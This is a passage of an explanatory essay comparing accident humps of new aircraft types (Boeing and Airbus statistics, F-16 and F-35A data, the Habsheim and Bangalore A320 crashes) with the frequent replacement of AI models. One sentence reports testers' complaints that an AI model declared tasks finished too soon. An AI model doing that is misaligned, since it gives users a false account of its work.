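# New-type accident humps and the frequent replacement of AI models

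## Aircraft types, AI model generations and operating experience

New aircraft types have often had more accidents per flight in their first years than later in service. This new-type accident hump fades as the manufacturer learns what goes wrong, engineers correct the design and crews get used to the aircraft. These improvements depend on operating experience, which is what people learn from real use of a system rather than from testing before release. Developers of artificial intelligence replace their models every few months. Frequent replacement might keep discarding the experience that lowers accident rates, or enough of that experience might apply to the next model that each one starts out safer than the last.

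The A320 entered service in 1988, according to Airbus, and airlines still fly the A320 family. In autumn 2026, Google released four AI models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

AI developers sell several lines of models side by side, usually a large, expensive one and smaller, cheaper ones, and each line has its own sequence of releases. The table below gives the number of days between releases in five of these lines. The dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog*, Google's log for its Gemini API (the interface through which other software calls the models) and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For OpenAI's two latest flagships, *OpenAI launches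 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September 2026, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates that of its successor to 17 November.

| Line | Releases, in order | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus | 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 (22 Sep 2026) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 60 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), 4.6, 5, 5.5 (28 Sep 2026) | 141, 133, 90 | 121 |
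| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra (17 Nov 2026) | 50, 76, then 131 for the last two steps together | 64 |
| Google, Flash | 3 preview (17 Dec 2025), 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 (2 Sep 2026) | 153, 63, 23, 20 | 65 |
| Google, top tier | 3 Pro preview (18 Nov 2025), 3.1 Pro preview, 4 Argon, 4 Neon (18 Nov 2026) | 93, 236, 36 | 122 |

The last row leaves out Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google made generally available eight days before Neon, because Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

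The average intervals range from two to four months, but individual intervals vary much more. While Google was releasing Flash models three weeks apart, its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not appeared in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Anthropic's small model, Haiku, went 357 days without a successor. Users also do not all switch when a new model launches, since old versions usually stay available for a while. In late November, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still the default in CodeMender, Google Cloud's tool for finding and fixing security flaws, although the tool could also run three newer models.

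### Types, versions and what retraining changes

An aircraft type is a design that an aviation authority certifies once, after which the manufacturer can build thousands of aircraft to it. A derivative type, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, is one that the authority certifies as a modification of an earlier type. A derivative can differ a good deal from the aircraft whose certificate it extends. Airbus sorts commercial jets into four groups by technology, and it places the original 737-100 and -200 in the second group and the MAX in the third.

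A model version is one fixed set of trained weights offered under its own name or date. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. A model generation is a new model, usually from a new training run, that replaces its predecessor as the main product. GPT-6 Astra is a clear example. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips and presented it as a generational leap, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The o3-pro model, which OpenAI released in June 2025, is at the other extreme. It used the same underlying model as the earlier o3 and simply reasoned for longer, so OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* referred readers to the safety report for o3, which is much like certifying a derivative aircraft type on its parent's record.

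A model's name doesn't reliably show which kind of change has happened, so counting replacements by name will miss some. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without renaming it. It also offers developers a name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever snapshot it currently prefers, and tells them to expect regular updates.

Retraining a model changes its weights, and every answer depends on those weights jointly. A mechanic can replace a valve without altering the wing, but nobody can yet make such an isolated change to a large neural network with much confidence. A retrained model may therefore behave differently on inputs where the developer intended no change.

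Much of an AI product lies outside the weights, however, and developers change those parts separately:

- Instructions. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives ahead of the user's message.
- Filters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user of Fable 5 may in fact be reading Opus.
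- Tools. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that edits files by line range, where the old one had rewritten them whole. Customers who ran it on Google's servers and read only its output had to change just the agent's name in their requests. Those who ran the tools on their own machines also had to adapt their software to the new tools.
- Serving. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers and noted that the weights were unchanged.

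These changes are easier to undo than retraining, but they can still introduce faults. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two settings for how long GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers, and mistakenly lowered a third, for users who wanted the longest reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February. Developers also tend to change several layers at once. GPT-6 Astra arrived with a new way of keeping notes during long sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as 9to5Mac reported. If such a session goes wrong, the cause could be the new weights, the new note-keeping or a combination of the two.

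### Accident rates and the bathtub curve

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use measured in flights, flight hours or miles. Two hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair) give a rate of 2 per million if they occur in one million flights, and 0.2 per million if they occur in ten million. Airbus charts hull losses per million flights as a ten-year moving average, which smooths the year-to-year jumps that a few rare accidents cause. At the recent pace of releases in the Opus line, ten years would include about sixty models.

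AI has no settled unit of exposure. Requests, tasks and hours of unattended work are all candidates, but they give different rates, because one request may be a spelling question and the next an order to rebuild a program. Calendar time is a poor substitute because it includes periods when a model is unavailable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the public could not use the model for about 19 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 came out.

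Reliability engineers plot failure rate against age in a bathtub curve, which is high at first, then low and flat, then high again as parts wear out. The quantity on the vertical axis is the hazard rate,

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)},$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of units that have failed by age $t$ and $f(t)$ is the rate at which that share grows. Put plainly, it is the failure rate at age $t$ among the units that have lasted that long. A common way to model each stretch of the curve is the Weibull form, $h(t) = (\beta/\eta)(t/\eta)^{\beta-1}$, in which $\eta$ sets the time scale. The rate falls with age when $\beta$ is below 1, stays constant when $\beta$ equals 1 and rises when $\beta$ is above 1.

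The failure rate in a batch of pumps falls early on without anyone learning anything, because pumps with bad welds break in the first weeks and leave behind those that were better from the start. The accident hump of a new aircraft type looks similar on a graph, but the rate falls mostly because people find causes, alter parts, rewrite procedures and retrain crews.

Software resembles the aircraft type more than the pumps. Every copy of a program is identical, so there are no weak copies to weed out, and copies do not corrode. The design faults are all present on the first day. Suppose that fault $i$ causes a failure on a randomly chosen request with small probability $p_i$. The failure rate per request is then roughly

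$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i,$$

added up over the faults that nobody has yet corrected. If the developer leaves the program alone and people go on using it for the same mix of tasks, $\lambda$ stays flat. It falls when somebody corrects a fault, and it tends to fall fastest at the start, because the faults with the largest $p_i$ turn up soonest. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and fixed a small bug in its handling of images eight days later. The rate can also climb. Users may bring new kinds of task, attackers may discover weaknesses, and a correction may add a fault of its own. So old software can fail more often than it used to, without any physical wear.

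The formula fits ordinary code better than it fits a neural network. A programmer can often remove one fault without changing the others, but further training that lowers one $p_i$ in a model may raise several others.

### Design, users and builder

Operating experience accumulates in the corrected design, the people who use it and the organisation that builds it. Replacing an aircraft type or AI model threatens the experience held in each of these in a different way.

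In aviation, once engineers have strengthened a bracket, every later aircraft of the type has the stronger bracket. An AI developer can put a correction into a model's weights or into the systems around them, and the choice affects whether the correction carries over to the next model. In October 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, made with guidance from mental health experts, that trained the model to recognise users in distress more accurately. It retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, a little over four months later, and the corrected weights went with it. OpenAI probably trains later models on the same material, but it has to make the correction again in each new set of weights and check that it worked. A filter outside the weights can stay in place if it still suits the new model.

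Users' experience forms a mental model of what a system will do and when they can trust it. A pilot knows how an aircraft behaves in a crosswind, and a regular user of an AI model knows which tasks it does badly and how to word a request. When the system is replaced, users keep this knowledge, but it may now be wrong, and a wrong habit can be worse than none (psychologists call this negative transfer). OpenAI warns that reasoning-time settings are not directly comparable between models, so a user who has learned when the longer setting helps has to learn it again. When Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from its apps in January 2026, it provided a guide to adapting to new model personas. Some users have no pause in which to adapt. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations that people had begun with it continued automatically on newer models.

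When a model retires, its builder still has the incident records, test suites, training data and staff who remember what went wrong. This is the strongest reason to expect carry-over, the share of experience gained on one version that still holds for its successor. For example, Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved developers' complaints about the wordiness of Flash models. But a test suite built around the old model's failures may miss the new one's. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted that Gemini 3.7 Flash came out just three weeks after the previous Flash update, so probably little of what users learned about 3.6 in that time could have reached the training of 3.7. Such lessons more likely arrive a version or two late, if the staff who learned them are still working on the problem.

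### Two expectations about replacement

On one view, each replacement restarts the early period of high risk, because new weights bring new faults and users still expect the old model's behaviour. The speed at which AI models are introduced makes this worse. An airline takes delivery of a new type a few aircraft at a time, so relatively few flights go through the worst of the hump. An AI provider can move a large body of work to a new model in a day. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google was automatically sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. There is also weak evidence of new faults. Keverenge reported that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of the model declaring tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and without a count of uses, the complaints cannot show that GPT-6.2 failed more often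 than GPT-6 Astra.

The opposing view is that each replacement starts with its predecessor's faults removed. Evidence from aviation supports this view. Airbus reports that the third group of jets, with better navigation displays and a system that warns crews of terrain ahead, had far fewer fatal accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground. The fourth group added computerised controls that keep an aircraft within safe limits, and had fewer accidents from loss of control in flight. That group has the lowest accident rate of the four and made about 21 million of the more than 35 million flights in 2025. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft made 79% of those 21 million flights. It also credits regulation, safety culture and training for the long decline in accident rates. Rates over the whole life of a group also reveal little about the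 first years of any one type. Still, manufacturers seem to carry lessons from earlier aircraft into new designs.

Both views can be right about the same release. Take some invented numbers. A model starts at 10 failures per million requests, and corrections bring it down to 4 before its successor arrives and starts at 7. The successor is safer than the old model was at launch and more dangerous than the old model was at retirement. The starting rate can be written as

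$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = S + (1 - c)R + N,$$

where $S$ is the rate from faults that the old model never lost (4 here), $R$ is the rate that corrections had removed (6), $c$ is the carry-over and $N$ is the rate from new faults. For simplicity this assumes that better training removes none of $S$, which is unfair to the second view. A start at 7 could mean that half the corrections failed to carry over and nothing new went wrong ($c = 0.5$, $N = 0$). It could equally mean that every correction held and the new model brought faults of its own ($c = 1$, $N = 3$). The developer would need better records in the first case and better testing before release in the second, and the failure rate alone cannot tell it which.

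It also matters whether the early period lasts for a certain amount of use or a certain length of time. A fault that appears once in ten million requests will appear about ten times a day in a service that handles a hundred million requests daily, so rare faults show up quickly in a popular model. But somebody still has to notice the pattern, trace it and correct it, and users have to change their habits. Heavier traffic does not speed up that work much. A widely used model could be through the hump within days if it lasts for a certain number of requests, but if it lasts for months of human work, a model with a successor due in sixty days may be replaced as the main product before the hump ends.

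## Accident rates of new airliners and fighters

Boeing used to chart the new-type accident hump directly. Its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) plots accident rates against years since introduction for four groups of Western-built jets: the first generation, including the Boeing 707 and the DC-8; the second, including the 727 and the DC-9; the early wide-bodies, including the first 747s; and the group current in 2001, from the MD-80 to the 777. Boeing counted 758 accidents between 1959 and 2001 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. It calculated rates per departure because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight hours or the number of aircraft.

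The vertical axis of the chart runs to 60 accidents per million departures, which makes the later groups hard to tell apart. *Are new airliners less safe than older the two first years after* (2018), a question on the forum Aviation Stack Exchange, is about a later chart of the same four groups. On that chart, the newest group settled below 2 accidents per million departures, a lower rate than any older group's, but in its first year or two its rate was higher than those of the second generation and the early wide-bodies. Another forum user thought all four curves looked like bathtub curves, but wasn't sure that numbers so small could support a conclusion.

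The first jets faced problems that later new types did not. Weener (1992), then Boeing's chief engineer for reliability and safety, pointed out in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that piston airliners landed slowly, used short runways and were fairly forgiving to fly. He suggested that the early jets' poor record could reflect older technology in a new operating environment. He wrote that designs, simulators, airports and navigation aids had since improved, and that airlines had organised their crews better.

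Pilots also used to learn and practise in real aircraft much more than they do now. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 74 hull losses since 1959 on training, test, ferry, positioning and demonstration flights, only one of which was in the last ten years. Better simulators probably explain much of that fall. Some of the early-jet hump therefore came from training in real aircraft, which airlines have largely given up.

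The later accident rates of first-generation jets suggest that these charts reflect more than design faults. Between 1992 and 2001, when the 707 and DC-8 were more than thirty years old, first-generation jets had 27.2 accidents of all kinds per million departures, against 1.5 for the current group. Wear may have contributed, but the old jets had also moved to different operators and work. All five of their accidents in 2001 happened in South America or Africa. In that decade, cargo, charter and other flights outside scheduled passenger service had 2.32 hull losses or fatal accidents per million departures, about twice the rate of 1.18 for scheduled passenger flights. If a change of operators can raise a type's accident rate late in its life, its first operators can also affect its early rate.

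A single accident-rate curve for a whole generation of airliners hides differences between the types in it. The A320 entered service about eight years after the first jets in the group Boeing classes as current. If years are counted from those first jets, the A320's first year is year nine.

### The first two years of Boeing types in US data

Woch, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2023) measured the hump in *Comparison of flight safety between different aircraft modifications*. They sorted US accident and incident records from 1982 to 2007 for the Boeing 737, 747, 757, 767 and 777 by how long each variant had been in service. Incidents, which are less serious than accidents, were on average 4.84 times as frequent in a variant's first two years as in the following eight, and accidents were 7.16 times as frequent. From the third year, the rates stayed within a small range.

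These are rates per aircraft, but Woch and colleagues had no direct count of how many aircraft of each variant US airlines were flying. They estimated it by working out the world fleet from Boeing's delivery records, assuming that every aircraft served for 25.7 years, and multiplying that by the US share of the world's airline passengers. They printed this share as 21.08%, but the division gives 21.2%. They used the same share for every variant and every year, although the world total behind it, 4.37 billion passengers, dates from well after 2007.

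The exact US share assumed doesn't affect the ratios of 4.84 and 7.16, because it appears in both the early and late rates and cancels out. But the ratios would be wrong if the real share changed as a variant aged. US airlines were often Boeing's first customers. United was the first airline to fly the 767 and the 777, and Eastern was the first to fly the 757. If US airlines flew 75% of a new variant's fleet in the first two years and 40% later on, the method would overstate the early rate by a factor of about 3.5 and the later rate by about 1.9. A measured ratio of 7.16 would then correspond to a true ratio of about 3.8. These two shares are invented, but the method probably does overstate the ratio for several of the variants.

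Counting per aircraft rather than per flight adds an error whose direction is harder to guess. An airline may be cautious and fly a new aircraft less at first, or it may fly its newest and most efficient aircraft the most. Pilots and airlines may also report minor incidents more readily on an unfamiliar type, which would affect the incident ratio more than the accident ratio.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the early fleets are too small. Woch and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.026 that an aircraft would be destroyed in the first two years after its variant's launch. According to Boeing, the world's jets averaged about 1,060 departures each in 2001. At that rate, an aircraft would make about 2,100 flights in two years, and the probability would equal about 12 destroyed aircraft per million flights. Over their whole service lives, the 757 has lost 0.28 aircraft per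 million departures and the 767 has lost 0.55. Even a sevenfold hump would raise those rates to only between 2 and 4. Woch and colleagues agree that the probabilities are high, and attribute this to their use of only the first two years.

They attribute the fall after the second year to corrected design defects and revised training programmes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their data support a hump in the events that US investigators recorded for these Boeing types, but the hump's true size could easily be half of what they report.

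### Small numbers and hidden humps

A new type flies little at first, so a single accident can produce an alarming rate. One accident in 200,000 flights is 5 per million. To see how little that figure means, treat accidents as rare and independent events. The number of accidents $N$ then follows a Poisson distribution,

$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number, the true rate multiplied by the number of flights. Now look for the values of $\mu$ that fit an observed count of one. At $\mu = 5.57$ there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing one accident or none, and at $\mu = 0.025$ there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing any. These are the ends of a 95% interval. Dividing both by 0.2 million flights gives a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million. A rate at the bottom of that range would be about as good as the best modern airliners achieve, and one at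 the top would be a catastrophe.

A clean record is not much more informative, because a type with a true rate of 15 accidents per million flights would still have a 5% chance of completing its first 200,000 flights without an accident.

Concorde is the extreme example. Its hull-loss rate was zero for more than twenty years, until the crash near Paris in July 2000. The next edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) put its rate at 12.05 per million, higher than that of any other type still in service. Neither rate was a good measure of how dangerous Concorde was.

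The table below applies the same calculation to Concorde and to three newer types. The counts and rates come from Boeing's 2002 edition for Concorde and its 2026 edition for the others. The intervals are calculated from those figures.

| Type | Hull losses | Rate per million departures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, to 2001 | 1 | 12.02 | 0.3 to 67 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, to 2025 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 1.0 |
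| Airbus A350, to 2025 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 2.6 |
| Airbus A320neo family, to 2025 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.2 |

The A350 has a higher accident rate in the table than the 737 MAX, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Lifetime averages also don't show when the losses occurred. Both MAX losses occurred in the type's first two years of service, and the millions of flights since then have lowered its average rate.

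The Boeing 787 has no hull losses in the 2026 edition because Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause investigators had not yet classified. With counts this low, one classification decision can determine whether an airliner has any recorded hull losses.

Hull losses are so rare that even a large hump could go unnoticed. Suppose a mature type loses 0.1 aircraft per million flights and the rate is 7.16 times as high in the first two years, the figure Woch and colleagues found for accidents in general. If the type makes 500,000 flights in those two years, the expected number of hull losses is 0.36, with a 70% chance of none. An analyst would need about 28 such types to expect ten early losses. There haven't been that many new airliner types with comparable technology since the 1980s, so it may never be possible to tell from hull losses alone whether modern airliners have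 a hump.

One forum reply attributed the early peak to small numbers, since a single accident among very few flights can distort the rate. This explains why individual types have erratic early rates, but it wouldn't produce a hump in an average over many types, because types that happen to crash early should be offset by others with an early rate of zero. The average is biased if people choose which types to study after hearing about the crashes, or leave out the types that had none.

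Hull losses may also understate the hump. Airbus notes that as an aircraft loses value, less damage is enough to make it not worth repairing. After the same hard landing, an airline may repair a two-year-old aircraft but scrap a twenty-year-old one, and only the scrapped aircraft counts as a hull loss. Fatal accidents do not have this bias, but they are even rarer.

Pooling many types and years reduces the noise, but it can also remove the hump. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* draws a curve for each of four generations of airliner, starting in the tenth year after the generation entered service and leaving out any year in which it made fewer than one million flights. The curve for the fourth generation begins in 1997, the A320's tenth year, and its first point is an average over the previous ten years, so any early peak is averaged with the safer years that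 followed. Later types such as the A350 joined the generation when it was making many millions of flights a year, so their early years barely affect the curve.

For 2025, Airbus gives ten-year average rates of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for third-generation airliners and 0.04 for the fourth generation. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground, the rates are 0.13 and 0.02. The fourth generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, so the comparison between mature fleets rests on a lot of data. It cannot show the accident rate of any of these types when it was new.

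### The F-16 from 1975 to 2012

Fighters crash much more often than airliners, which makes their early years easier to study. *F-16 Flight Mishap History* (2012), a table of US Air Force records, lists flight hours and accidents for every year since the first F-16s flew. It counts Class A mishaps, the most serious class of US military accident, which involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set cost.

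The F-16 had 30.6 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in 1979, 8.9 in 1981, 15.8 in 1982, 5.0 in 1984 and 1.9 in 2012. Most single-year rates are noisy, so grouping the years gives a steadier picture. The 1979 rate comes from two mishaps in 6,527 hours, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 111. In 1975, a single mishap in 161 hours gave a rate of 621. The rise from 1981 to 1982 could also be due to chance, since 1981 had only five mishaps.

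| Years | Flight hours | Class A mishaps | Mishaps per 100,000 hours | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | 92,000 | 14 | 15.2 | 10 |
| 1982 | 107,000 | 17 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 1983–1984 | 350,000 | 21 | 6.0 | 18 |
| 1985–1989 | 1,431,000 | 66 | 4.6 | 65 |
| 1990–1994 | 2,149,000 | 87 | 4.0 | 86 |
| 1995–2003 | 3,245,000 | 102 | 3.1 | 92 |
| 2004–2012 | 2,519,000 | 44 | 1.7 | 30 |

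The rate shows a clear hump. It fell by more than half after 1982, when the fleet had flown about 200,000 hours. It stayed well below its early level from then on, changing little for about a decade before falling further.

A simple curve describes the long decline well if it uses the cumulative rate, which is all the mishaps so far divided by all the hours so far. The cumulative rate was 15.2 per 100,000 hours at 92,000 hours, 7.1 at 1.02 million and 3.55 at 9.9 million. If it falls as a power of accumulated hours $H$, then the first and last points give the exponent:

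$$\frac{\ln(3.55/15.2)}{\ln(9{,}895{,}000/92{,}400)} \approx -0.31, \qquad C(H) \approx 15.2\left(\frac{H}{92{,}400}\right)^{-0.31}.$$

Each doubling of hours cuts the cumulative rate by about 19%, since $2^{-0.31} \approx 0.81$. The curve predicts 7.2 for the middle point, and the actual value is 7.1.

The curve fits well partly because the rate is cumulative. Early mishaps stay in the total, and their weight shrinks as flight hours accumulate. If the F-16 had stopped improving in 1994 and continued at 4 mishaps per 100,000 hours, its cumulative rate would still have fallen from 5.0 to 4.4 by 2012. The current rate is a stricter test. Differentiating the total number of mishaps, $C(H) \times H$, gives a current rate of $0.69\,C(H)$, which predicts about 2.4 mishaps per 100,000 hours for 2012. The actual average over the last five years of the table was 1.48. The F-16 improved more slowly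 than the curve in the early 1990s and considerably faster after 2003.

The hump years also account for a small part of the F-16's losses, because few of the aircraft were flying yet. Before 1983, the fleet flew only 2% of the hours and had 9% of the Class A mishaps that it accumulated up to 2012.

### The F-16 and the F-35A

The US Air Force bought the F-35A to replace the F-16. It lost 26 F-16s in that fighter's first 200,000 flight hours. Its tables record one F-35A destroyed in roughly the same number of hours.

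Chance cannot account for this difference. An observed count of 26 gives a 95% interval of 17 to 38 for the expected number, and a count of one gives 0.03 to 5.6. The new F-35A's one loss in about 200,000 hours is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.98 for the mature F-16 fleet between 2008 and 2012. The interval for the F-35A's rate reaches 2.8, so it may not have been safer than a mature F-16, but it had no early accident hump close to the size of the F-16's.

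Comparing the two fighters gives a rough estimate of the carry-over $c$ in the previous section's formula, $\lambda_{\text{new}} = S + (1-c)R + N$. The F-16's loss rate fell from 13 to about 1 per 100,000 hours, so $S$ is about 1 and $R$ about 12. The least favourable rate for the F-35A is 2.8. If it had no new faults, $(1-c) \times 12$ is 1.8 and $c$ is 85%. Any new faults would make $c$ higher, so 85% is a minimum. If better design had also removed every fault that the F-16 never lost, $S$ would be zero and the minimum would drop to 77%. In both cases, the F-35A had most of the improvement from the start of its service.

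Not all of this came from lessons learned on the F-16. More than thirty years separate the two aircraft, and in that time the Air Force and its suppliers also learned from many other types, including the F-22. The whole service had become safer. Its manned aircraft had 0.94 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2021, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). That average includes transport aircraft, which crash less often than fighters, but the F-16's own record shows that fighters also became much safer. Training changed too. The F-35 has no two-seat version, so pilots prepare in simulators and make their first flight in it alone. The Air Force may also have used the two fighters differently, and harder flying causes more crashes.

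Counting destroyed aircraft is best for this comparison because the other counts depend on the cost threshold for a Class A mishap. The Pentagon has raised that threshold over the years, and moderate damage to a very expensive fighter can exceed it. But counting only destroyed aircraft could miss a hump in less serious accidents. Air Force Times' *Fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020) reported that F-35 mishaps in classes A to C rose from 17 to 20 in 2019, and F-22 mishaps from 45 to 57. Both aircraft flew fewer hours, so their mishap rates rose considerably. The Air Force Safety Center named the advancing technology of newer aircraft as a leading cause.

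That explanation is less convincing because mishaps rose more among older aircraft in the same year. F-16 mishaps rose by 34% and those of the A-10, an attack aircraft from the 1970s, by 39%, compared with 18% for the F-35. Something that affected the whole force probably contributed to these increases, though the F-35A may also have introduced new faults that damaged aircraft without destroying them.

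The airliner data support the same conclusion, but much more weakly. The five newest types in Boeing's 2002 edition (the 717, 777, A330, A340 and the 737 series that preceded the MAX) had no hull losses by the end of 2001. The 777 was a largely new design, so its clean record did not come from reusing a proven airframe. Among more recent types, the A220 and A330neo had none by the end of 2025. Modern airliners crash so rarely that some of these types would probably have clean records even if every new type had an accident hump. But the records do rule out a return to accident rates close to those of the first jets.

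The 737 MAX is the exception among these newer types. Two were lost in two years, even though the MAX was a derivative of an aircraft with decades of service. Experience with an earlier design can carry over to most of a new one but not to the part that changed.

### Calendar time and accumulated use

A hump might end after a certain number of years or after a certain amount of flying. Charts like Boeing's cannot distinguish the two. A type's age and its accumulated flights rise together, and so does the calendar year, since

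$$\text{calendar year} = \text{year of introduction} + \text{years since introduction}.$$

The 707's accident rate fell during the 1960s while the type was getting older, accumulating flights, and benefiting from better airports and air traffic control. Woch and colleagues found that the early period lasts two years, but they sorted events by years since launch, so they could only measure it in calendar time. They would have needed to sort the same events by accumulated flights to see whether the drop followed flights more closely than years.

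Comparing two types that accumulate flights at different speeds could help show whether the hump lasts for a fixed number of years or of flights. The A350 and the A320neo entered service within about a year of each other, but Boeing's rates imply about 2 million departures for the A350 and about 25 million for the A320neo family. If the hump lasts for a fixed number of years, the A320neo should have made many more flights at the higher rate and had more early accidents. If it lasts for a fixed number of flights, the two types should have had similar numbers of early accidents. Each has had one hull loss, which fits a fixed number of flights, but one loss each is far too little evidence to settle the question.

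The F-16's record is better suited to the question, because its annual hours rose until 1991 and then fell by more than half. The mishap rate improved most sharply between 1982 and 1984, when the fleet's accumulated hours and age were both growing quickly in relative terms. From 1985 to 1994 the fleet flew 3.6 million hours, more than six times as many as in all the years before. The number of times accumulated hours had doubled since the start of 1983 nearly tripled over that decade, yet the mishap rate fell only from 4.6 in the first half to 4.0 in the second. Between 1995 and 2012 accumulated hours little more than doubled, but the rate fell by over 60%.

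Hours doubled almost three times between the end of 1984 and the end of 1994, which, according to the fitted curve, should have cut the current rate by nearly half. They doubled a little more than once after that, which should have cut it by about a quarter.

Neither clock fits this pattern well. The later fall may have come more from changes across the whole Air Force than from experience with the F-16. The fleet also changed as the F-16C and D replaced the original A and B models from the mid-1980s. The new versions may have brought some new faults during the plateau years and better equipment later. The table combines all versions, so these effects cannot be separated.

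Humps appear to last a few years partly because young fleets grow fast. The F-16 fleet more than doubled its accumulated hours in 1982 alone, while the last doubling in the table took sixteen years, from 1996 to 2012. If the accident rate fell 19% with each doubling of accumulated hours, a plot of the rate by year would still show a steep fall followed by a long flat stretch.

Airliner accident rates also levelled off. Weener reported that the world's jets lost about 1.5 aircraft per million flights throughout the fifteen years to 1990, although airlines were adding many millions of flights a year. US airlines had been flying several aircraft a year into the ground until 1975, when the US aviation regulator ordered them to install ground proximity warning systems. Unlike the overall rate, these accidents then dropped abruptly to zero and stayed there for years. Old and new types got the systems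 at the same time, so on a chart of accidents by years since introduction, the drop would appear at a different age for each type.

The warning system also shows why a fix takes time even after someone has invented it. Early versions gave many false alarms, so pilots got into the habit of checking their other instruments before responding. That habit could be fatal, because a crew often has only a few seconds to pull up. Flying more hours revealed the problem, but fixing it required manufacturers to make the warnings more reliable and airlines to train pilots to act on them at once.

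The same caution applies to using the F-16's curve for AI models. A service that goes from one million requests to 100 million in a day has doubled its use more than six times. At the F-16's rate of improvement, its cumulative failure rate would fall by about three quarters. But the F-16's curve reflects years of investigation, repair and retraining as well as flying, so there is no reason to expect the same fall from use alone.

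## Accident investigations of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 MAX

Accident rates can show that a new type was more dangerous at first, but finding out why requires examining individual crashes. Investigators have done this for the A320, a new design, and the 737 MAX, a derivative.

The A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers interpret the pilot's inputs and decide how to move the control surfaces. Airlines lost three A320s in the type's first four years.

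### Habsheim, June 1988

On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew an A320 with 136 people aboard low over a small French airfield at an air show. The airline had received the aircraft two days earlier. The *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* (1989), by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructs the plan. The captain meant to fly level at 100 feet and slow down until the nose was as high as the computers allowed, while the first officer adjusted the engines to stay at 100 feet. The computers would stop the wing from stalling however hard the captain pulled back on the stick.

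That protection worked, but the crew began their descent late, with the engines at idle, and levelled off at about 30 feet. Another safeguard automatically applies full power when the nose gets too high, but it does not operate below 100 feet, and the captain had planned to disable it anyway. About five seconds after he called for full power, the tail touched the trees beyond the runway while the engines were still speeding up. Three passengers died in the fire.

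The investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. They thought the A320's new features might have made the captain overconfident, and training may have encouraged this. Instructors demonstrated slow flight with the engines already running fast, so the aircraft climbed as soon as the pilot asked for more power, which it could not do from idle. Both pilots had more than 10,000 flight hours, but the captain had only 138 on the A320 and the first officer 44. The captain also headed Air France's A320 training subdivision.

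The BEA recommended no change to the flight controls. It wanted A320 training to stress that the usual limits on performance still applied, and air show flights to carry no passengers. It also suggested studying whether spoken height announcements should go to the pilots' headsets as well as the cockpit loudspeaker.

### Bangalore, February 1990

*Airbus A320-231*, in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) library of past crashes, describes an Indian Airlines accident on approach to Bangalore on 14 February 1990. The crew expected the automatic thrust system to hold 132 knots. The pilot flying was on the first of ten supervised flights to qualify as captain. He asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, but his supervisor probably turned the wrong knob and set an altitude of 700 feet, which was below the runway. The system went into "idle/open descent", a mode in which the engines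 stay at idle and the pilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose.

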